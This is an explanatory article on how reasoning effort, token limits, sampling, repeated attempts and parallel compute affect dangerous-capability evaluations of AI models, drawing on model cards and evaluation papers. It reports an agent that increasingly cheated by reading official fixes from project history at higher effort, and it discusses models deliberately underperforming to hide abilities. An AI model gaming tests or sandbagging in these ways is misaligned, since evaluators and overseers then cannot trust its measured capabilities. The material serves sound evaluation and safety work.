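# Choosing reasoning effort, thinking budget and sampling settings for dangerous capability tests

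## The settings a tester chooses and what each one does

Dangerous capability tests evaluate whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. They often cover biology, where the worry is a weapon made from a pathogen, and cyber, where the worry is attacks on computer networks. AI developers, outside firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests around the release of a model. A developer usually publishes the results in a model card, also called a system card, which comes out with the model and reports its safety tests.

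Test results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. Several developers have written their own safety frameworks, which define capability thresholds, or levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines "High" capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

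The tester decides how long the model may reason, how many tokens it may use (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and how many attempts count. The same model can get very different scores depending on these choices, which together are called the configuration. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, noted that performance on one long virology design task varied strongly with configuration. OpenAI ran all its threshold tests on GPT-5 at a higher verbosity, or tendency to write at length, than its paying customers could select at the time. It reported this in a note to a software-engineering result, where few readers interested in biology would look.

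### What the tests look like

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, the model has to exploit a security weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on over 100 public challenges, ranging from web servers with exploitable bugs to cryptography puzzles, and an in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional difficulty. The model works through a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. OpenAI's scaffold passed the model's commands to a Linux machine and returned the output. Grading needs no judgement because the flag is either right or wrong.

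A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. OpenAI's "Online Retailer" scenario required the model to break into a shopping site through its database, reuse login credentials and put these actions in the right order. The model received only the goal and one access key.

Biology tests consist largely of questions. One set, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has 350 virology questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. The median expert scored 22.1%, and every model in OpenAI's comparison did better. For another, TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had personally used, planted errors in them, described the failed result and asked what to fix. Such a question usually takes a single call (one request to the model and its reply), while a cyber range can take dozens or hundreds, so a setting that hardly matters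 for biology questions may strongly affect a cyber result.

### How much the model thinks in one call

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before its answer. The reasoning effort setting guides how much it thinks, with levels such as low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation for the Claude models, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects everything the model writes, including its tool calls (the commands and searches it issues), which become fewer and terser at lower levels. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude may skip thinking on simple tasks at low effort, while at max it always thinks, with no constraint on depth. Setting effort too low typically produces a complete but shallow answer, or an agent (a model running in a loop with tools) that skips a search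 or stops early.

More effort also changes what an agent does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels across eight models and four benchmarks while holding the tasks, prompts and scaffolds fixed. On software-repair tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, its average run grew from 14.7 calls to 28.4 as effort rose. Sol also cheated more, reading the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh in the original version of that benchmark. Once the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Published solutions exist for many public CTFs too, so a tester who raises the effort of an agent with web access has to check whether it solved the additional tasks by looking up the answers.

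The highest effort level does not always produce the highest score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks and the closest of the four benchmarks to a cyber test, Sol solved 76 tasks at high and 73 at xhigh. It solved five tasks only at xhigh and eight only at high. Each task ran only once per level, and when the researchers examined four runs per task on another benchmark, such reversals appeared at about the rate expected from chance. The drop of three is therefore weak evidence that xhigh is worse, but better evidence that a tester who runs only the highest level cannot assume they have found everything the model can solve.

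Sun and colleagues describe effort as a multiplier on computation rather than a cap, which would leave easy tasks cheap. On tasks that every level solved, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. OpenAI's developer guide describes models that reason adaptively and use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. These descriptions are compatible, since a model may use fewer tokens on an easy task than on a hard one at every level and still use several times more on the easy task at xhigh than at low. The setting "none" turns reasoning off where a model allows it, but this can raise the cost. On tasks that it solved at every level, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls on average with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

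### Why "high" differs between developers

The labels look like a common scale, but Sun and colleagues list at least five mechanisms behind them:

- OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation.
- With Qwen3, from Alibaba, the software that runs the model interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a cap.
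- DeepSeek trained specialist versions of V4 under different penalties on length, and then taught one model to imitate them.
- Moonshot AI penalised Kimi K3 in training for runs that went over a token budget set for each problem. In agent tasks the count included what the model wrote into its tool calls.
- Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a cost for every token.

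A cap like Qwen3's stops the reasoning wherever it happens to be, whereas a length penalty in training teaches the model a habit of reasoning at a certain length, which it may exceed on a problem that seems to need more. "High effort" can therefore mean quite different things in two developers' model cards. Sun and colleagues add that training with length penalties doesn't ensure that a higher setting does better on any particular task.

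The same effort level can also produce different amounts of thinking in models from one developer. Anthropic warns that this is the case for Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, and recommends measuring again. Defaults differ too. Most Claude models run at high effort when the user specifies nothing, but Opus 5.5 runs at medium, one level below Opus 5. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, states that among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.1 defaults to no reasoning, earlier models default to medium, and GPT-5 Pro accepts only high. "Default settings" in a model card therefore tells the reader little unless the card also gives the level.

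### Caps on a single call, and answers that never finish

A thinking budget is a cap on the reasoning tokens in one call. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* defines it as a number of tokens and notes that Claude may not use all of it, especially above 32,000. Anthropic later deprecated explicit budgets on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and recommended effort instead. Researchers with open-weight models can still impose a budget directly through budget forcing, which *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes. When the reasoning reaches the limit, the software inserts a marker that ends the thinking, followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model has to reply at once. If the model tries to stop before the limit, the software inserts "Wait," and the reasoning continues. If the budget is too small, the model still answers, but from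 incomplete reasoning.

The output limit is a separate, stricter cap that covers reasoning and the visible answer together. Generation stops when the call reaches it. OpenAI's guide warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, so the customer pays for the reasoning and receives an empty reply with the status "incomplete". OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. For some Claude models at xhigh or max effort, Anthropic suggests starting from 64,000.

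Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the token limit can hurt performance. He ran one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and changed only the number of tokens allowed in each reply.

| Output limit (tokens) | Correct answers | Replies cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
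| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

Every row used the same model. In a separate run with its thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning used all 256 on average, the average answer length was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. No tester would choose a limit of eight tokens, but 256 was once a reasonable allowance for benchmarks with short answers, and testing software keeps its old defaults. Verma recommends publishing every score with the token limit, the actual reply lengths, the share of replies that hit the limit, and the conditions under which generation stops.

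The same fault seems to affect stronger models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares several on competition mathematics problems. Two of them, a Kimi model and a large Qwen model, averaged exactly 2,048 tokens per reply and got nothing right. Because 2,048 is a power of two, a common choice for token limits, the average suggests that every reply was cut off there. In a dangerous capability test, this kind of error makes a model look safer than it is, because the grader counts an unfinished answer as wrong.

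### How much the model may spend over a whole attempt

An attempt is one independent run at a task, from start to finish. In an agent's attempt, the model proposes a command, and the scaffold executes it, adds the output to the history, and calls the model again with the longer history. Effort and thinking budgets apply to each call. The total token budget caps the attempt's combined input, output and reasoning tokens across all calls.

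Effort and total budget are independent settings, though readers of model cards often confuse them. An agent at max effort with a small total budget can think hard about a few steps and then run out of tokens, while one at low effort with a budget of many millions of tokens can take hundreds of quick steps. Anthropic's *Task budgets* makes the same distinction between effort, which controls how thoroughly Claude reasons about each step, and a task budget, which concerns the total work in the agent's loop.

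Most of the tokens processed in an attempt may be earlier history that the model processes again on each call. If every call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, an attempt of 50 calls produces 100,000 new tokens, but the model also processes about 2.45 million tokens of old history. A budget of one million tokens therefore allows far more calls if the tester doesn't count the repeated tokens, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing whether they are counted.

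When the budget is too low, the attempt ends partway through the work and the grader records a failure, however close the agent was to succeeding. How the run ends also depends on the type of limit. Anthropic's task budget is advisory. The model sees a running countdown and uses it to set priorities and finish gracefully. An enforced cap is applied from outside the model. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes one that tracks a session's cost and pauses the session at the limit, with files and tool state intact, so that the user can raise the cap and let the agent continue. An agent with a countdown may give up a promising line of attack that would use much of the budget, well before the budget runs out, which an agent without a countdown has no reason to do.

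Some testers limit turns or hours instead of tokens. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, gave the model 50 turns per challenge. It solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The result for the hard challenges applies only to runs of up to 50 turns. A turn limit most restricts an agent that takes many small steps. Since higher effort tends to produce more tool calls, raising effort under a fixed turn limit can end the run sooner. Under a time limit, results also depend on hardware, because a model completes fewer steps in an hour on slow servers than on fast ones.

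A large budget doesn't help a model that stops before using it up. On OpenAI's cyber range, the main GPT-5 reasoning model solved none of the five scenarios without hints, while the smaller GPT-5 mini solved one of them twice in 30 attempts. OpenAI thought this was probably because the larger model's runs were typically shorter.

Long attempts can also fill the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The usual solution is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary and the model continues from there. Without compaction, an attempt ends when the window is full, even if most of the token budget remains. However, the summary may omit a password or a failed approach that the agent then tries again. A related setting controls whether the model can still use its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 kept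 the visible history of a conversation but dropped the reasoning from earlier turns; GPT-5.6 keeps that reasoning.

### Temperature, repeated attempts and parallel compute

A model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, and temperature controls how the software picks among them. At zero it always takes the most likely candidate. At higher values it takes unlikely ones more often, so the output becomes more varied and eventually erratic. If the temperature is too low, repeated attempts resemble one another, which defeats much of the purpose of repeating them. Testers of commercial reasoning models often cannot change the temperature. OpenAI's reasoning models have generally accepted only the default, and Anthropic has not allowed a changed temperature together with extended thinking. Sun and colleagues left sampling settings at the defaults throughout. Anyone who runs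 an open-weight model can choose the temperature freely, and Wu and colleagues used 0.6. Even zero does not ensure identical output. Verma found that swapping one internal software component changed the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

Because runs vary, testers make several attempts, and then need a rule for turning them into one score. Three rules are common:

- **pass@1** is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Testers often run several attempts and average them, which gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity.
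- **pass@k** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Under pass@12, eleven failures and one success count as a solved task.
- **consensus@k** takes k answers to the same question, treats the most common one as the model's answer, and grades only that.

A model that gets a question right one time in twelve would probably earn credit under pass@12 and, if its wrong answers tend to agree, almost certainly none under consensus@12. A test with too few attempts can miss rare successes. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, an earlier model with a browser and other tools, failed a range scenario called Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 attempts at its release, then solved it once in 30 attempts when OpenAI repeated the test for the GPT-5 card. Attempts can also use different settings. Sun and colleagues tried a policy that starts at the lowest effort and retries at the highest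 after a verified failure. Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench was 88.6% under this policy, compared with 83.0% at the fixed top setting. Part of that gain may come from the second attempt, which the fixed setting did not get.

With parallel compute, the system runs several lines of reasoning at once and combines them or chooses among them, so the user or tester receives one answer and counts one attempt. OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5 that works this way, GPT-5 Pro, and offers a pro mode with the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. The mode is set separately from effort, so a request can use medium effort in pro mode or max effort in standard mode. A test without parallel compute leaves out whatever the combining step adds, and people disagree about whether a developer must test the Pro version separately.

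### Four answers to one question

With this many settings, a tester can honestly report a range of scores for one model, but deciding whether the model crosses a capability threshold requires a yes or a no. Developers and their critics have put forward four views on which configuration should represent the model's capability. Some would report the strongest configuration found through serious elicitation (trying to draw out a model's best performance), because an attacker would look for it too. Others would report the standard setting, which most people use, and treat its results as a proxy for those of stronger settings. Evaluators who care most about comparing models prefer to give every model the same fixed budget. A fourth group would replace the single number with a capability curve, which plots a model's score against the computation the tester allowed.

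## The case for reporting the strongest configuration

The case for reporting the strongest configuration is that developers use safety tests to decide on safeguards, so they need to know what the model could do for a determined attacker. Attackers choose their own settings. Someone trying to get into a company's network can set effort to max, leave an agent running for days and start again whenever it fails. A customer comparing models, by contrast, wants to know how well each one performs at the setting and price they will use.

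### Why a low score at a weak setting shows little

Let s(c) be a model's score in configuration c, and let A be the set of all configurations an attacker could use. The score that matters for safety is the attacker's best score, which is the highest s(c) in A.

Suppose a developer tests one configuration from A. The attacker can copy it, so the attacker's best score is at least as high as the developer's. If the developer's score is above the capability threshold, the model has the ability. If it is below, another configuration in A may still exceed the threshold. As a small example, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent solved one cyber range scenario only when it got more attempts.

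A developer can conclude from a low score that the attacker would fail too only if the tested configuration is at least as strong as anything in A. The attacker's best score then cannot exceed the developer's. This upper-bound argument is why people who hold this view want high effort, large budgets and many attempts.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two kinds of low score. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a harmless model always fails the test. If the settings are so weak that a dangerous model would also fail 80% of the time, a failure lowers the estimate only to about 17%. If the settings are strong enough that a dangerous model would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers it to about 2%.

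Setting every parameter to its maximum doesn't guarantee the strongest configuration, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results at high and xhigh effort showed. The tester has to try several configurations and see which does best, and an attacker may still know a technique that the tester doesn't.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give a lower bound on a model's ability, but give an upper bound only if the model cooperates, since a model that deliberately underperforms can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Allowing more tokens and attempts doesn't solve this, because the model can hide the ability at maximum effort too. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes a similar warning from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the research institute Mila, who told the Canadian House of Commons that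 current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score at the strongest setting is therefore at most some evidence of safety, assuming the model was trying.

### What critics have asked developers to do

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, applied this reasoning to GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025. The system card concentrated on the main model and the standard reasoning version, and he asked why it didn't focus on GPT-5 Pro, the version that uses parallel compute. He wrote that OpenAI's tests for severe risks "should exclusively check pro for any test not run under time pressure", and said only that the reason should be obvious. The likely reason is that Pro's main drawbacks are its slower speed and higher cost, and someone who spends months planning an attack can tolerate both. This would also explain his exception for time pressure, since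 a slow answer may be useless to an attacker who has to react to a defender. The same dispute arose over a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

Besides stronger settings, Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to test a version of GPT-5 retrained to be as capable as possible in biology. OpenAI had done this for its open-weight gpt-oss model but not for GPT-5, which is more capable. He said he understood why, but asked that OpenAI at least run the test before letting customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own data).

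Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic under-elicit their models and publish too little for outsiders to judge by how much. In some of his examples, the developer records a failure where a real user would simply fix the problem, such as when the model lacks a crucial tool, gives up too early or puts its answer in the wrong format.

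His examples show how large the effect can be:

- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
- Meta ran a set of cyber tests on its models and got low scores. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
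- Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had got 0.51 from the same model on the same part.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. Not all of them concern the settings discussed here. The other researchers improved Meta's result by letting the model reason step by step and use tools, and Anthropic warned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The DeepMind case is the clearest because the change was in how many attempts counted, though the test was about AI research rather than biology or cyber. Still, the examples show that a developer can be wrong by a factor of two or more without outsiders being able to tell from the model card.

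He also recalls that Anthropic once planned to score tasks by pass@10, because it thought a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. Unlike the argument about persistent attackers, this one treats a rare success as a sign of what somewhat better elicitation would achieve, so it would apply even to an attacker who had only one try.

### Open weights and the CWM assessment

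The upper-bound argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The provider of a hosted model controls part of A, because it decides which effort levels to sell, can limit or charge for attempts, and can close an account that keeps making harmful requests. Mowshowitz noted that, on OpenAI's figures, GPT-5's safeguards would work reasonably well if failed attempts got an account flagged, but not against someone with unlimited independent tries. Zhang points out that once the weights are public, the developer can't recall the model, monitor its use or update its filters. An attacker can then choose any output limit, run any number of attempts, and keep adopting better scaffolds for as long as the files exist.

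Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) is an example of testing with this in mind. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small open-weight model, with 32 billion parameters, for writing and reasoning about code. Song, Ney and colleagues first published the assessment for Meta in September 2025, and the later version is dated May 2026. Meta compared CWM with three open models already available: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

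Meta gave all four models an output limit of 65,536 tokens, the highest any of their developers had used, so that long reasoning would not be cut short. It took the other settings from the developers' recommendations or their published capability reports, and ran gpt-oss at high effort. It raised Llama's temperature from 0 to 1 for the agentic cyber tests so that repeated attempts would differ. For each area, it tried a range of system prompts, reported the highest performance it saw and published the prompt that produced it.

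The cyber tests used pass@10, because challenges often have several solutions and real attackers get many opportunities. On 40 professional-level CTFs, CWM and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10, gpt-oss solved 11 and Llama solved 7. In another test, each model had to take over ten practice machines. Meta told the models which kinds of vulnerability were present, and when a model failed an intermediate step, Meta gave it the answer so it could continue. No model took over any of the machines. Failure with that much help is better evidence of a limit than failure without it, which is also the reasoning behind the upper-bound argument.

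Meta did not apply the approach fully. Its agents had only two tools, a command shell and Python, and Meta acknowledges that richer tools might have revealed more ability. It also left out malicious fine-tuning (retraining the model to remove its safety training or add harmful skills) because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption fits badly with open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else to download. Meta noted that models sometimes described how to solve a challenge in general terms without carrying out the steps, possibly because of safety training, and that fine-tuning might change this.

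Meta argued that releasing CWM would add little risk because it was no more capable than models people could already download. It never claimed to have found CWM's absolute limit. Its comparison requires elicitation to be about equally good for every model, which is easier than finding the best any attacker could do. But the assessment can't serve as a ceiling on what a skilled attacker could get out of CWM.

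### Where to stop

Testers can always add more attempts and tokens, so "the strongest configuration" has no natural limit. A model that solves a challenge in 1% of independent attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and over 99% in 500. With enough attempts, any task that the model has some chance of solving counts as solved, and a developer can learn little from the score about how worried to be.

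One reply is to stop increasing the budget where the gain flattens. Meta gave each cyber attempt 15 minutes because successful runs usually finished well before then, and it saw negligible additional success after that point. The rule is easy to apply, and readers can check it if the developer publishes the data. But results can flatten before a model reaches the limits of its ability. The model may stop early, as the main GPT-5 model apparently did on OpenAI's cyber range, and results that are flat with two simple tools may rise again with better ones. A test can also end before the gain flattens. METR noted that GPT-5's performance had not completely levelled off as tokens increased, and that the model might have benefited from a larger budget.

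The other reply is to stop where the cost exceeds what the attacker in question could pay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework to this effect, but wants more detail on what resources OpenAI assumes those attackers have. Zhang offers a way to fill in the amounts, based on what terrorists and criminals have actually spent:

| Tier | Budget | Example of spending at this level |
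|---|---|---|
| Minimal | under $1,000 | a stabbing in 2010 that cost about $75 |
| Low | $1,000 to $50,000 | an attempted train bombing in Germany in 2006 |
| Moderate | $50,000 to $1 million | the September 11 attacks, about $900,000 in 2026 dollars |
| High | $1 million to $10 million | ransomware campaigns by the Conti group |
| Substantial | over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million in 2026 dollars |

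Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which fell into the two lowest tiers. Records of expensive operations are sparse, and Zhang treats the top tier as preliminary.

The choice of tier can decide the result. Suppose one attempt at a challenge costs $50 and the model succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker with $1,000 can afford 20 attempts and has about an 18% chance of at least one success, while an attacker with $50,000 can afford 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to succeed. The example overstates what the money buys, because real attackers have other expenses and need to recognise a success. But it shows why a developer can't identify the strongest relevant configuration without first specifying the attacker. Zhang suggests matching elicitation to the attacker's skill as well, with simple prompt tricks for a beginner, and fine-tuning and custom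 scaffolds for an expert.

If the score flattens at $5,000, it doesn't matter whether the attacker has $50,000 or $1 million. If the score is still rising when the attacker's budget runs out, the result holds only up to that budget, and a separate test is needed for a richer attacker. In either case, it helps to fix the budgets in advance so that nobody can stop at a convenient score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this for tests of repeated attacks on a model's safeguards, because tests with different attempt budgets address different questions about the attacker.

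### The best of many scores is usually too high

Trying many configurations and reporting the best score can overestimate performance. Each measured score is the true score plus some luck, and the top configuration has often had more luck than the others. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with several equally good prompts. Their scores on a limited set of examples will differ a little, so a researcher who picks the highest-scoring prompt will overestimate its performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

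On a small cyber test, reporting the best score can considerably overstate a model's ability. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each of 40 challenges in a single attempt under all five configurations tested, each configuration's score will typically be off by about 7 points, and the best of the five will average about 33%. Luck affects scores less in real tests, because a model usually solves some challenges nearly every time and others almost never.

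Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on a real model. They ran Qwen2.5-7B in eight configurations, combining two temperatures, prompts with and without worked examples, and step-by-step reasoning on or off. They then simulated two ways of testing. In one, the tester grades 64 answers per configuration, and all configurations share the same questions. In the other, the tester splits 64 questions so that each configuration gets its own eight. The table shows by how many percentage points the winner's score exceeded the true score of the best configuration.

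| Benchmark | Same 64 questions for all eight | Eight separate questions each |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| MATH-500 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

Shared questions help because an easy set raises every configuration's score together, which doesn't change which one scores highest. They also allow more questions per configuration. Viakhirev and colleagues prove a ceiling on the error, and a tester can calculate this ceiling without running anything else. For M configurations on shared questions, with scores that don't tend to move in opposite directions, the ceiling is (M − 1)/M times the square root of the summed variances of the scores. It is loose, at 14.9 points for the MMLU-Pro case, where the actual error was 3.1.

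In tests of 11 open-weight models, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also finds a consistent upward bias from publishing the winning configuration's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that one leaderboard score was 0.9 points too high, and notes that keeping the questions private doesn't help because the problem is sampling noise.

In the CWM assessment, Meta tried six system prompts on four sets of multiple-choice biology questions. The best prompt beat the worst by 3.5 to 5.1 points, but the 95% confidence intervals on CWM's final scores for three of the sets were about 6 to 8 points either side, so some of the best prompt's apparent advantage may be luck. Using no system prompt did best or tied for best on three sets, and prompts that cast the model as an expert virologist or a panel of specialists did worse. Meta then ran all the text-only questions without a system prompt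 instead of choosing the best prompt for each set. It reported 31.2% on the human pathogens test, although a prompt telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step had scored 34.0% in the trial.

For a safety decision, this error at least errs on the side of caution, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas under-elicitation makes it look safer. It is also usually much smaller than the failures Stein-Perlman describes, inflating scores by one to three points on shared questions, compared with a jump from 0.15 to 0.72. It does more harm when people compare models, because a developer who tried thirty configurations will report a higher score than one who tried three, even if the models are equally capable. It also matters near a threshold, where a few points of luck could trigger expensive safeguards.

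The error affects estimates of how often a model succeeds. If an agent finds a hidden flag that it could not have guessed or looked up, it solved the challenge, however many configurations were tried. But a correct answer to a multiple-choice biology question can be a lucky guess, which becomes more likely as more configurations are tried.

The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of tasks and measure it again on others. In the MMLU-Pro case with shared questions, the winning configuration's true score was on average only 0.4 points below that of the best one available, so the tester had picked a nearly optimal configuration but published too high a score for it. Biology question sets are often large enough to split, but a dozen exploitation challenges, like the private set Meta wrote for CWM, are hardly enough. With so few, a tester would do better to run the chosen configuration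 again on the same challenges. Fresh attempts remove the advantage it got from lucky runs, though they can't show whether it happens to suit those twelve challenges.

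## The case for letting the standard setting stand in for stronger ones

OpenAI mostly tests its ordinary thinking models rather than the Pro versions, which are its strongest configurations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the results for GPT-5.5 "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel compute. Substituting a weaker setting for a stronger one runs against the upper-bound argument, but there are good reasons for it, and in some cases they are enough to justify it.

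### Why one set of weights might need only one set of tests

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Pro runs on the same weights as the standard version, so both have learned the same things. If training didn't teach the model how to exploit a certain kind of bug, running it eight times in parallel shouldn't help.

Suppose a Pro system runs n independent lines of reasoning, each right with probability p, and returns one of them. Its answer can be right only if at least one line is right, so its chance of success is at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is zero, this ceiling is zero for any n. With eight lines, the ceiling is about 15% when p is 2% and about 83% when p is 20%. A real system will fall short of these ceilings because it has to pick the right line without an answer key. So the weights determine which problems are out of reach, but a model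 that usually fails at the standard setting could succeed quite often in Pro.

In practice the gain can be much smaller than this formula suggests. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If each attempt had had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task, four attempts would have solved about 96%. The actual gain was much smaller, evidently because chance affects the outcome on only some of the tasks. A system that ran four such attempts in parallel and returned one would have gained at most 12.8 points over a single attempt. This limit doesn't apply to a system that merges partial findings from several attempts into an answer that none of them reached alone.

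OpenAI's scoring of some cyber tests already covers part of this gain. For GPT-5.5's capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each and reported pass@12, the estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts finds the flag. A system that runs twelve lines of reasoning and picks one therefore can't do better in a single attempt than the standard model does under pass@12. On tests that count single attempts, the standard score measures none of Pro's possible gain.

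Another argument is that an attacker with access to the standard model can already get something close to Pro. They can send it the same question twenty times and ask a model to choose the best reply. This doesn't quite reproduce Pro, because OpenAI hides the full reasoning, but the attacker can ask for a summary of the reasoning in each reply and give those to the model that chooses. If OpenAI has established that the standard model is safe even when someone builds software around it, Pro gives attackers little beyond convenience.

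The argument depends on that "if". In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound and lists longer runs and different scaffolding among the things that could bring out more ability, so it can't assume that the standard tests covered everything a scaffold could add. The argument also gives OpenAI a reason to test Pro. If attackers can build a rough version themselves, testing the real Pro reveals something about the standard model too, and OpenAI already has the scaffold.

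The safeguards also depend less on the setting than on the model. OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to refuse harmful cyber requests. A fast classifier also checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity and passes relevant ones to a second model, which can block the response. OpenAI may review or ban accounts that keep triggering these monitors. These safeguards act on requests and responses, regardless of how many lines of reasoning produced the response. However, OpenAI does adjust safeguards to ability. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates Sol and the smaller models Terra and Luna as High in both biology and cyber, but tailors the safeguards to each model's capability profile. If a weaker model can justify different safeguards, a stronger setting might too.

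Testing stronger settings also costs more. Two outside researchers spent about $6,000 running a public biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use the cheaper Thinking version. OpenAI could easily afford that, but agentic cyber tests use far more tokens. The UK AI Security Institute allowed GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its cyber ranges. At the $10 per million input tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra, such an attempt would cost $1,000 or more before discounts for repeated text, and parallel lines of reasoning would multiply this. Time before a release is probably scarcer than money. SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on April 23. Those versions differed slightly from the released one, so even the standard model's results were partly a stand-in for those of the released model.

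### From o3-pro to GPT-6 Astra Pro

The practice began before GPT-5. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it published no separate card and referred readers to the o3 card, because o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that this misses the purpose of a system card, which is called that because the model is not the only thing that matters. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would hardly differ and other launches were coming, it should have said so. He thought lax processes would become more dangerous over time. Mowshowitz, who later made the same complaint about GPT-5 Pro, wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own results, since they were presumably different from o3's.

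Brundage was asking for less than Mowshowitz. OpenAI could satisfy him by publishing its reasons without running more tests, and two months later it did. In the GPT-5 card of August 7, 2025, OpenAI explained that it had found the thinking model's safety results to be strong proxies for GPT-5 Pro and therefore "did not rerun these evaluations". That explanation introduces a chapter on how the model behaves (whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to bypass its training, or deceives users) rather than the tests of dangerous capabilities.

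For biology, OpenAI made an exception and also tested Pro, explaining that parallel compute can raise performance on some evaluations and that the model was near the High threshold. It applied the High safeguards to the model with or without parallel compute. On the cyber range, however, it reported results for o3, ChatGPT agent and two GPT-5 thinking models but not for Pro, and still concluded that the whole GPT-5 series fell below the High threshold for cyber. The standard model had failed every scenario without hints, so OpenAI may have thought it was too far from the threshold for Pro to matter, although the short runs had probably lowered its score.

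GPT-5.2 Pro followed on December 11, 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026. In both cases OpenAI's published safety results covered the Thinking version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that Irregular, an outside security firm, ran that model at xhigh effort with compaction and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. But readers could not tell from the card how much better Pro was.

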